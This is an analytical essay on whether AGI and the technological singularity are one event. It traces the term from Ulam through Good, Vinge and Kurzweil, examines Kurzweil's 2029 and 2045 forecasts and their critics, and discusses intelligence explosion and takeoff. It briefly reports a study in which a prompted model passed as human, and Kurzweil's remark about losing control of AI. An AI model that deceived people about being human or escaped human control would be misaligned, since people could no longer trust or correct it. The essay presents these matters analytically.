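# Whether the technological singularity and the arrival of artificial general intelligence are one event

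## What AGI, superintelligence and the singularity mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history that technology would cause, in most accounts through machines more intelligent than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Many writers treat the arrival of AGI and the singularity as the same event. But Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist whose books popularized the word "singularity", expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

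The sixteen years between Kurzweil's dates for AGI and the singularity do not settle whether they are one event, because he could be wrong about either date and other writers define "singularity" differently. "One event" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the two terms have the same meaning, that AGI and the singularity happen at the same time, or that one causes the other.

### AGI, superintelligence and takeoff

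"About human level" does not specify which human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses the median person. This bar is modest in that the median person has never done AI research and could not immediately start, but it is demanding in that a system has to clear it on most cognitive tasks at once. Present systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so by the time their weak abilities reach the median, their strong ones will be far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things already. Other authors set the bar at the skilled professional, and this choice alone can move the date of AGI's arrival by years.

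Superintelligence is an AI system far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. AlphaGo does not qualify, because it beats the best human players at the board game Go but does nothing else. Genewein and colleagues set a demanding standard for "far above", requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and want the machine to do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could pass the test.

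These two definitions are far apart. A machine as good as a competent expert in every field would be much more than a median-level AGI but still well short of outdoing a whole research field. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a machine could be called a superintelligence of a sort, but they place it between their two definitions. Neither definition specifies how long a system, or a series of systems, would take to get from one level to the other. This transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called takeoff, and takeoff speed refers to how long it takes.

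Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, a feedback process in which AI contributes to building its more capable successors, with or without human help. In the weak form, for example, an AI system writes or sorts the training data for the next model. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that this already happens. In the strong form, AI systems do all of the research themselves, which is the limiting case of automated AI research (AI research and development that AI systems do in part or in full). The generation time is the time from one system to the better system it helped to make.

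An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems design better AI systems. If each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before, or takes longer, AI systems may keep improving themselves without an explosion. A rapid rise would also not count if it happened because governments had built a hundred times as many data centres. The definition does not mention AGI, so whether self-improvement needs a human-level machine to get started is an empirical question.

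### From von Neumann's remark to Kurzweil's book

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician and pioneer of electronic computing who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that this acceleration gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

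Ulam wrote only that one sentence on the subject. It comes between von Neumann's worry that people might stop valuing abstract science and a passage about his sense of humour. It does not mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata. It is also unclear which of the two men chose the phrase "essential singularity", a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value and so approaches no single one. Ulam adds on the next page that von Neumann liked to comment on history in a mathematician's language, often ironically, so the phrase may have been partly a joke.

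In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He did not call it a singularity. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he expected the explosion to change society "in an unimaginable way" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

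Good starts from an ultraintelligent machine, which in present terms is a superintelligence rather than an AGI, since it beats the cleverest person at everything. A machine at the level of the median human would fall far short of his definition, and it might not be able to design machines at all, because the median human can't.

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. By his own account, in a 2001 magazine interview that appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he first used the term on a panel in 1982. He then used it in a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece compares the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black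 hole, because the world past that point would be beyond human understanding and a science-fiction writer could no longer extrapolate to it honestly.

The essay that people usually cite came a decade later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) defined the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He named its cause as the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and saw four routes to them, including AI and improvements to the human brain. He thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary technical progress. For Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it humanity would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

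He predicted in the abstract that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. In the body of the essay he was more careful, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has only a few years left. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

Vinge clearly distinguishes human-level AI from his singularity, but he expects little time between them. If people can create human equivalence in a machine at all, he writes, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". He gives no figure for "shortly". His reasoning elsewhere in the essay suggests why he thought the step was small. He counts a human-equivalent mind running at very high speed as weakly superhuman, and making one would take only a faster computer. Strong superhumanity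 would be more than extra speed. Vinge questions how much speed alone could achieve, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

In the 2001 interview, Vinge barely distinguishes human-equivalent intelligence from smarter-than-human intelligence. He first says he was struck in 1982 by how different things would become, and how soon, if anyone ever got a human-equivalent intelligence. A few sentences later, he says the fundamental reason for the singularity is that technology creates something smarter than human. He could move from one to the other because he expected the interval between them to be short. Readers who did not share that expectation, or did not notice it, could easily conclude that human-level AI is the singularity.

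Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word "singularity" to a mass audience and changed its meaning again. Kurzweil extrapolates exponential trends in computing power and uses the word for a very large expansion of intelligence at a late point on the curve. He says explicitly that quantities there become vast but not infinite.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

By 2007 the word "singularity" had so many uses that Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools in the short essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He gives each school a fairly modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

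Accelerating change is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The core claim requires only that the pace of change keep rising, while the strong claim also requires the curves to stay smooth through wars, recessions and the exhaustion of whatever method last drove them. AGI is one of the thresholds the curve crosses on its way up, but it isn't part of the definition. A world in which medicine, energy and computing improved ever faster would still fit this meaning even if nobody managed to build AGI.

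An exponential curve also has no corner, because it looks the same at every point once you rescale the axes. Anyone who wants to put a date on this kind of singularity therefore has to choose which level counts as important.

Yudkowsky calls the view he credits to Vinge the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole from beyond which no light escapes. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the future will then differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it will move, you must play at its level. The illustration seems to me to undercut the strong claim, because less intelligent minds can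 still predict some things about a smarter mind's future. A club player who has no idea what Deep Blue's next move will be can still predict with great confidence who will win.

An event horizon therefore requires that a mind beyond the human range exist and that ordinary people's forecasts about what comes next fail badly and broadly. AGI is again not part of the definition. A machine of median human ability would be about as hard to predict as a human stranger. A person with a sufficiently good brain implant could bring about the horizon even if no AI were near human level.

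The remaining school, which Good and Yudkowsky himself advocate, takes the singularity to be an intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest humans creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 others, a single improvement would lead to nine more in total before the chain died out. At an average of 1.1, the chain would continue until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stopped it.

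For a singularity in this sense to happen, the average has to stay above one long enough to carry machines far past human ability, and each round has to be quick. AGI is closer to this definition than to the other two, since a machine with all the abilities of a person could presumably design machines. But AGI is still not part of the definition. The process depends on skill at making better minds, which a system could have without being able to do most of what people do, and could lack even if it matched the median person at most things.

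Yudkowsky points out that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, forecasting 2099 by extending today's hardware trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both the event horizon, which rules out such forecasts, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old trend. He complains about authors who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". He also credits Vinge with coining the word, but this is true only of its modern use, since Ulam had used the word in 1958.

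The division into three schools is useful, but individual writers don't always fit neatly into one. Vinge's essay belongs to all three. He gets his dates from the hardware trend, defines the singularity by the failure of our models, and expects an "intellectual runaway", which a few pages later he also calls the essence of the singularity. If the three ideas have been mixed together, much of that mixing was already present in this founding essay.

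Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, to mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Singular growth would pass every finite level before a fixed date. Exponential growth never does that, since even a quantity that doubles every week is finite in every week. Genewein and colleagues note that common usage has drifted away from the mathematics, and that people now apply "singularity" to the outcome of any rapid takeoff, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

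### How the two terms ran together

The *New Yorker* of 4 April 2011 described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes as strong as humankind, "if not stronger". The passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes, was prompted by the victory of Watson, an IBM computer, on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* It misstates Kurzweil's view, because he expects machines to match human ability sixteen years before the singularity. The phrase "if not stronger" merges these two thresholds, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that Kurzweil had separated them.

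The dictionary's own definition, in an entry last revised in November 2023, describes the singularity as the point where technological innovation radically transforms society, and especially the point where artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. "Outpaces" places the singularity beyond human-level AI, but the definition names only AGI, not superintelligence.

The fullest scholarly example comes from writing on AI and law. Before discussing a legal singularity, *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (Eliot, 2020) lists three senses of "singularity": AI attains human intelligence, AI surpasses it and becomes superintelligent, or AI sets off an intelligence explosion. Eliot notes that people disagree about which of these is the singularity and which must occur together, and he counts seven combinations, with room for others. He reports that some people consider the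 arrival of AGI sufficient by itself.

Eliot sides with them for the purposes of his paper. He argues that nobody has good criteria for superintelligence, so it is unclear how we would tell a superintelligent machine from a human-level one that merely seems superintelligent to us. He adds that a human-level AI might have enormous effects, good or bad, without becoming superintelligent, because its owners could copy it and spread it worldwide. He also suggests a compromise, a singularity in two phases, with human-level AI first and superintelligence second.

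Eliot's complaint about criteria has some force, but less than he thinks. A threshold can be hard to detect and still differ from a nearby one that is easier to detect. AGI is also hard to detect, as the disputes over rival tests for it show. Eliot's paper also suggests how strongly the later meaning of "singularity" influences readings of older texts. He quotes Ulam's sentence about von Neumann and then explains that the sentiment at the time was that computers might eventually achieve human intelligence. That may have been the sentiment in the 1950s, but the sentence he quotes does not mention computers.

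Careful authors kept the terms apart that same year. In the handbook chapter *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Müller (2020) describes a sequence in which AI reaches human level, human-level systems develop superintelligent ones, these rapidly improve themselves, and the sharp turn that follows is the singularity. AGI is then a cause of the singularity, two steps before it. Müller and Eliot drew on much of the same literature, including Good and Kurzweil.

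### Three claims inside "one event"

So the sentence "AGI and the singularity are one event" can express at least three different claims.

Same meaning: "the arrival of AGI" and "the singularity" are two names for one thing.

Same time: AGI and the singularity are different things, and they happen at the same moment or very nearly so.

Cause: AGI arrives first and brings about the singularity soon afterwards.

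People unknowingly switch between the claim that "AGI" and "the singularity" mean the same thing and the claim that AGI will cause or precede the singularity. These claims are incompatible, because an event cannot cause or precede itself. An author who argues that AGI is the singularity because it will set off an intelligence explosion has given a reason to think that AGI will cause the singularity, but has concluded that the two terms are synonyms.

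First, the two terms do not mean the same thing, because AGI could arrive without a singularity. Suppose a laboratory builds a machine that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person, but running one copy takes all the computing power anyone can spare. The machine is an AGI by definition, but it adds only one mind to the billions of roughly the same quality that already exist. Technology does not speed up, the next year is no harder to foresee than before, and the machine is not much help with AI research. There has been no singularity in any of Yudkowsky's three senses.

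One can still insist, using Eliot's first sense, that a singularity has occurred, but then the great turning point in history has passed without changing anything. Eliot accepted that sense because people could copy a human-level AI and spread it around the globe, but that reason doesn't apply in a world with a single copy. I think this decisively refutes the claim that "the singularity" and "the arrival of AGI" mean the same thing, unless one simply stipulates that they do.

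The one-copy world might not last. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year on current trends, and they call this estimate conservative. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and a little under a thousand dollars in ten. The budget that ran one AGI would run about four thousand copies after six years and about a million after ten. If this led to a singularity, it would happen years after AGI arrived and would result from both AGI and cheaper computing.

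AGI and the singularity could arrive at the same time if a machine were brilliant at AI research but poor at most other things. Such a machine couldn't follow the plot of a film or plan a journey, so it would not be an AGI. Over one weekend it could design a successor, which designs another, until by Monday there is a system far beyond human ability at nearly everything. Eliot mentions a possibility like this, in which an intelligence explosion starts below human level and quickly passes it. AGI and the singularity would then arrive within hours of each other, and the claim that they happen at the same time would be true. The claim that they mean the same thing would still be false, because reaching human level and rapidly surpassing it are different events even when they happen on the same weekend. The claim that AGI causes the singularity would also be false, because the specialist machine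 would have caused both.

Most cases would be less extreme, and whether the two count as one event would depend largely on how long a gap is allowed between them. To a historian a thousand years from now, the sixteen years Kurzweil puts between AGI and the singularity could look like a single episode, as the Industrial Revolution does to us. To a government with a four-year term, they would be two separate problems, the second of which a later government would have to handle. Nobody can judge whether the two happen "at the same time" until the person making that claim says how long a gap would refute it, and few people do.

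Testing the causal claim requires knowing what AGI contributed to the singularity and how much later the singularity would have come without it. Suppose that AGI arrives and its owners put every copy to work on insurance claims and customer service, so that none does AI research. Human researchers carry on as planned and two years later build a superintelligence, which sets off an intelligence explosion. The causal claim would be false in this case, even though AGI came first and the interval was short, because the explosion would have happened on the same day without AGI.

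The causal claim could also be right about the cause but wrong about "soon". If AGI systems took forty years to do the decisive research, they would still have caused the singularity, but few people would call AGI's arrival and the singularity one event.

The causal claim is the only one of the three that anyone has argued for at length. Vinge's "shortly thereafter" and Müller's sequence are both versions of it, and Vinge and Müller quote the same passage from Good in support. That passage begins with a machine that outdoes every human at everything, including designing machines. Anyone who starts from AGI instead has to show that a machine of roughly human ability could do that design work too.

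## Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. His forecast is a version of the causal claim in which "soon" means sixteen years. During those years, he expects AI to go far beyond human level and people to merge with it. He published the first date in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the second in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and he keeps both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

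Kurzweil predicts that in 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Human judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell it from the people. Kurzweil reasons that a machine able to pass will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields and will have to hide its strengths, since solving every mathematics problem instantly would give it away. Such a machine would be well above the median-level AGI of Genewein and colleagues, and so already part of the way to superintelligence.

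Kurzweil's 2045 date marks the moment when humans have added to their own brains millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. By this definition, a machine could outthink all of humanity for ten years without bringing about a singularity, if human minds stayed as they were. Part of the gap between his two dates therefore comes from what he chose to measure.

### The law of accelerating returns

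Both dates depend on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. Kurzweil does not claim to know which company or kind of chip will win. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, he compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well.

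Kurzweil's main evidence is the growth in how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. On a logarithmic chart, this amount has risen in a roughly straight line since 1939, while the hardware changed from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He reports that, after adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it did in 2005. That is a doubling roughly every sixteen months, which matches the figure he gives.

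*Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking examples that suit the law and leaving out the many technologies that violate it. One of the charts the reviewer lists plots microprocessor clock speed, which has since come to violate the law too, because it stopped climbing at its old pace at about the time the book came out. Kurzweil had foreseen the change and wrote that chip makers were turning to many slower processors working in parallel. As a result, computing kept getting cheaper.

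The trend in the price of computing has continued despite the failure of one of its parts, as Kurzweil predicted. His law is much less secure as a claim about technology in general. He extends it by arguing that everything important, including medicine and manufacturing, will eventually consist of information technology. The 2029 date depends only on the computing trend and the right software, but the 2045 date also depends on this extension, because merging with AI requires devices that work inside living brains.

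### The 2005 calculation

Kurzweil first estimates the computing power of one brain from parts of it that researchers have imitated. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the image processing in the retina at a billion instructions per second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retinal tissue that does this processing, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions per second for the whole brain. Similar scaling from a model of human hearing also gives about 10¹⁴, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives 10¹⁵. Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be safe. He then rounds the human population up to 10¹⁰ and gets 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

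The rest of the argument compares this total with the computing hardware the world makes in a year. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (AI Impacts, 2015) reconstructs this part of the argument step by step, and its figures match those in the book. Kurzweil expects the world to spend a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, so a year's output would be a billion times what $1,000 buys.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
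|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New capacity made in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains together | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity, in multiples of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

For the early 2030s he also gives a higher figure of 10²⁹, which assumes specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the internet. That would be a thousand times the computing capacity of all human brains combined.

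The multiplication is correct, but the step from the first column to the second requires much faster growth than Kurzweil describes. What $1,000 buys has to rise a billionfold in about fourteen years, which means doubling every five or six months. Kurzweil says that information technologies double in power about every year, producing a billionfold increase in thirty years. Starting from the higher figure for the early 2030s leaves a millionfold rise, which still requires doubling every eight or nine months.

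Kurzweil's answer is that the rate of growth is itself rising. In the same chapter, he estimates that if he had underestimated the brain's computing capacity by a factor of a million, his dates would slip by about fifteen years, and by a factor of a billion, about twenty-one. The last thousandfold increase would therefore take only six years. Growth has not accelerated like this so far. At the sixteen-month doubling time given in the 2024 book, a billionfold increase takes forty years, so one that began at parity in the early 2030s would finish in the 2070s.

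In 2005 Kurzweil also forecast an earlier point on the curve, expecting $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, in *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, that the latest entry on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second for a dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about one seventy-fourth of his forecast for 2020. If performance per dollar doubled every sixteen months, it would reach the forecast level in about 2032.

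Kurzweil kept the 2029 date despite the shortfall because he had meanwhile lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed. The 2024 book puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second instead of 10¹⁶. The lower figure is defensible, and two of his three estimates in 2005 had pointed to it. But the hundredfold change equals almost nine years of progress at the current pace, and it happens to be about the size of the shortfall. In the Science Friday interview he used a third threshold, a trillion calculations per second, and said the trend was right on track to reach it in 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of his chart, then the sixteen-month doubling reaches it in 2028.

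Kurzweil accepts that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage that AI Impacts quotes. In 2005 he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that working models followed soon after the data. He thought it conservative to expect effective models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts replies that he shows only that this understanding is growing fast, not that it will be ready in time for the hardware.

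Neuroscientists have no such models, and AI advanced by another route. GPT-4 and Gemini, the systems that encourage Kurzweil in the 2024 book, are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of text and other data. So he may be right about 2029 even though he was wrong about how the software would arrive. This lends some support to his habit of trusting the overall trend over any particular project, but it also shows that he could not infer as much about software from the hardware trend as he thought.

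AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil wants to compare machines with all living brains but counts only the machines built in a single year. If output doubles every year, all the machines ever built amount to at most twice the latest year's production, so counting them all would bring the singularity forward by at most a year.

### Why the early 2030s do not count

On these figures, the machines produced in one year of the early 2030s would have as much computing capacity as all human brains combined. Kurzweil thinks the machines would be more capable than the brains, because they could share skills and memories instantly and run at full capacity all day, whereas he considers the capacity of human brains poorly used. He still places the singularity in 2045 rather than the early 2030s, because the earlier output "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence", while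 he thinks the billionfold output of the mid-2040s does.

AI Impacts objects that this gives no reason for choosing one date over the other. If the singularity is a particular event, it is unclear why it should occur when the year's new hardware is a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. The number might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but it is still unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound and disruptive transformation.

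The date of the singularity depends heavily on which multiple of human capacity is chosen as the threshold. If new capacity reaches parity with human brains in 2031 and climbs steadily to a billion times as much in 2045, as the table requires, it passes a thousand times human capacity in about 2036 and a million times in about 2040. A forecaster who accepted all of Kurzweil's premises about hardware could put the singularity in any of these years. An exponential curve has no point where growth abruptly changes, so only some fact about society or the mind could single out one year, and Kurzweil doesn't offer one.

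Kurzweil does not seem to have answered AI Impacts directly. His closest reply predates the objection by ten years, in the questions and answers on his 2005 book. He describes machines that match human intelligence, then far exceed it and merge closely with people. Asked whether that is the singularity, he says it is "just the precursor". He expects machines to go on redesigning themselves in ever shorter cycles, until technical progress is too fast for people without enhancements to follow. "That will mark the Singularity," he says.

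This is a better criterion than a round number because it describes something that would change. But he never connects it to the billionfold figure by saying how much computing it would take for unenhanced people to lose track of progress. If machines with as much capacity as all of humanity worked on research around the clock, most people would presumably lose track well before 2045. Kurzweil could reply that in the 2030s most of this capacity will be busy with other things, or that laboratories and factories will hold research back. Either could explain a delay, but the calculation includes neither.

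### The merger with machines

The human–machine merger is a clearer reason to keep the dates apart, and it has become more prominent over time. In 2005 Kurzweil imagined billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, traveling through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries. They would scan the brain from inside, connect it to other brains over the internet, and add to its intelligence. The biological part of the mind would stay at about its present capacity while the artificial part doubled every year. He thought the artificial part would predominate by the 2030s.

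In the 2024 book, Kurzweil's central step is a link between the cloud and the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought. He expects this link in the 2030s. Computers in the cloud would run extra layers of virtual neurons, and people would experience the results as their own thoughts. In a Science Friday interview, he compared it to having a phone whose answers appear in the mind without typing. His proposal still requires nanobots to make the connection. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, quotes him as telling the *Guardian* that they would enter the brain through the capillaries.

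According to the jacket of the 2024 book, AI will exceed human levels by the end of this decade, become "superintelligent" in the 2030s, and enhance human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In the text, Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help engineer the brain interfaces. AGI thus leads to superintelligence, superintelligence to the interfaces, and the interfaces to the singularity. If "singularity" is used in Good's sense, for an intelligence explosion, most of the sixteen-year gap between AGI and the singularity disappears, because Kurzweil expects AI to improve itself and become superintelligent in the 2030s.

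The merger also makes the 2045 date depend on nanotechnology. In 2005 Kurzweil said nanotechnology would reach maturity in the 2020s, but in 2024 he described it as still maturing during the 2030s. He has moved this prerequisite back by about a decade and kept the 2045 date. Clinical trials are another obstacle, because a device that goes into a healthy person's brain has to be shown safe over years, and faster computers can shorten only some of that work.

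The expansion of intelligence that Kurzweil predicts has shrunk over the years. His 2005 calculation gives a factor of a billion. In the accompanying questions and answers, he also describes intelligence "multiplied trillions-fold", though for the civilization that comes after. Smith, in a *Times of Israel* blog post, quotes a 2005 definition that also includes "a factor of trillions". In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, recorded before the 2024 book came out, Kurzweil spoke of millions. The 2024 book gives "millions-fold" and calls this expansion the singularity.

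The billion in the 2005 calculation is the ratio of a year's new computing capacity to the capacity of all human brains, while the millions in the 2024 prediction describe how far people will extend their own minds. The two are close enough to compare, because new capacity a billion times that of all human brains would average a billion brains' worth per person. Kurzweil has also described 2045 as the year when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. A millionfold goal is a thousand times lower, which is a difference of about thirteen years if capacity doubles every sixteen months. The old goal would therefore now fall in the late 2050s.

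Kurzweil's 2024 forecast of a millionfold increase fits the measured trend better than his 2005 forecast did. He writes that when people connect their brains to the cloud, the artificial part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Going from a thousand to a million takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at the measured rate. If the connection comes in about 2032, the ratio reaches a million in 2045. The forecast still doesn't explain why a million is the right number, and AI Impacts' objection still applies to it.

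The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, a review of the 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". His interviews support this. He told BBC Science Focus, in *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, that 2045 is the point "where we no longer have control of AI". That is hard to reconcile with the book, in which AI stops being a competitor and becomes an extension of ourselves, leaving nothing outside us to lose control to.

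### The Kapor bet and the Turing test

The 2029 date is easier to test. In 2002 Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $10,000 each on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the winnings going to charity. Kapor bet that none would. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, much of which nobody has put into words, so a good interrogator would be able to detect a machine that learned from text.

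Turing never specified exactly how to run the test, so the two men wrote their own rules, which Kurzweil describes as much more difficult than other versions. Three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, and each interview lasts two hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

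Machines already pass easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat with a person and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. With the same instructions, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 reached 56%. GPT-4o, without those instructions, reached 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

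The ELIZA result shows that the participants could recognize a poor imitation. But five minutes shared between two conversations leaves time for only a handful of questions, and most of the participants had no training in what to ask. Under the Kapor rules, a judge has two hours with each candidate, which is enough to teach it a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or try one of the odd requests known to trip up language models. The short test also seems to measure style as much as ability, since the instructions to play a character were important to GPT-4.5's result but did not make it more intelligent.

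So the experiments make Kurzweil more likely to win the bet, but they don't settle it. A win wouldn't establish that AGI had arrived, because the test takes place in text over a few hours and doesn't require a machine to finish a month-long project or learn a job. Kurzweil expects a machine that passes to be able to do these things too, but that is a separate prediction.

### His record as a forecaster

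Kurzweil often appeals to his forecasting record. In 2010 he graded one set of his own ten-year forecasts, 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct. That total includes 12 that he called "essentially" correct because he expected them to come true within a year or two of the deadline.

Other graders have been less generous. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, recruited volunteers to assess the same book. They found roughly as many of its 2009 forecasts wrong as right, which Armstrong thought a good result for predictions made ten years ahead. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he divided the book's forecasts for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned assessments. More than half of their verdicts were an outright "false".

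Much of the difference for 2009 comes from wording. If Kurzweil writes that a technology will be common, a grader has to decide what counts as common, and he has reason to be lenient when grading himself. The decline in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 forecasts is more informative, because he made both sets in the same book by the same method, and the ones that looked twice as far ahead did considerably worse. The 2045 forecast looked further ahead still, forty years from when he published it.

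Kurzweil's predictions have been most accurate on computing and AI. He told Science Friday that when he first gave the 2029 date, Stanford held a conference at which the average estimate was a hundred years. AI experts surveyed in 2018 still gave a date of about 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2029, and it has since been as early as 2026. Agreement among forecasters doesn't make a forecast true, but Kurzweil held this one for two decades while most experts thought it absurd.

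Kurzweil's forecasts in biology and nanotechnology have been much worse. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, when medicine would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He also expected cheap table-top machines in the 2020s that could make almost any product out of raw materials. The medical forecast was wrong, and there is little sign of the machines. The 2029 date depends on the kind of technology he has forecast well, but the 2045 date depends on nanobots in the brain, so his success with AI is weak evidence for the later date.

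### What he said in 2026

In a podcast interview in January 2026, Kurzweil repeated both dates but described the events differently. According to a published summary, he now defines AGI as expert performance in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them, which is stricter than most definitions. For the singularity, he required only that people become a thousand times more intelligent by merging with AI. The stricter definition of AGI and the looser definition of the singularity bring the two events closer together. In his 2024 book, he predicts that people will become thousands of times more intelligent as soon as they connect their brains to the cloud, in the 2030s. If a thousandfold increase is now enough, his own schedule no longer supports 2045 as the date of the singularity.

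In April, Kurzweil told HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029, according to 차's report in the South Korean newspaper *Kukmin Ilbo*, *커즈와일 "2032년 이후 노화 사망 사라질 것"*. He added that from 2032 medical progress would give people back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived. This is another forecast about biology, where his method has done badly, and its date is near enough to test the method fairly soon.

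In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), Kurzweil discussed whether people can and should merge with AI, but gave no dates. He now advises Subsense, a company that develops brain–computer interfaces, so he has a professional interest in the answer. He said that putting language and purpose inside a machine has "already been done" and is a way of "expanding who we are". On that view, human intelligence is already expanding, though nothing has yet been implanted in anyone's brain, and it will reach a certain level in 2045.

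## The argument that human-level AI leads to a singularity

The argument linking human-level AI to a singularity goes back to Good's 1965 passage about an ultraintelligent machine, which could design better machines than any person could. People would build the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it designed a machine better than anything people could build, the new machine would also be better than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

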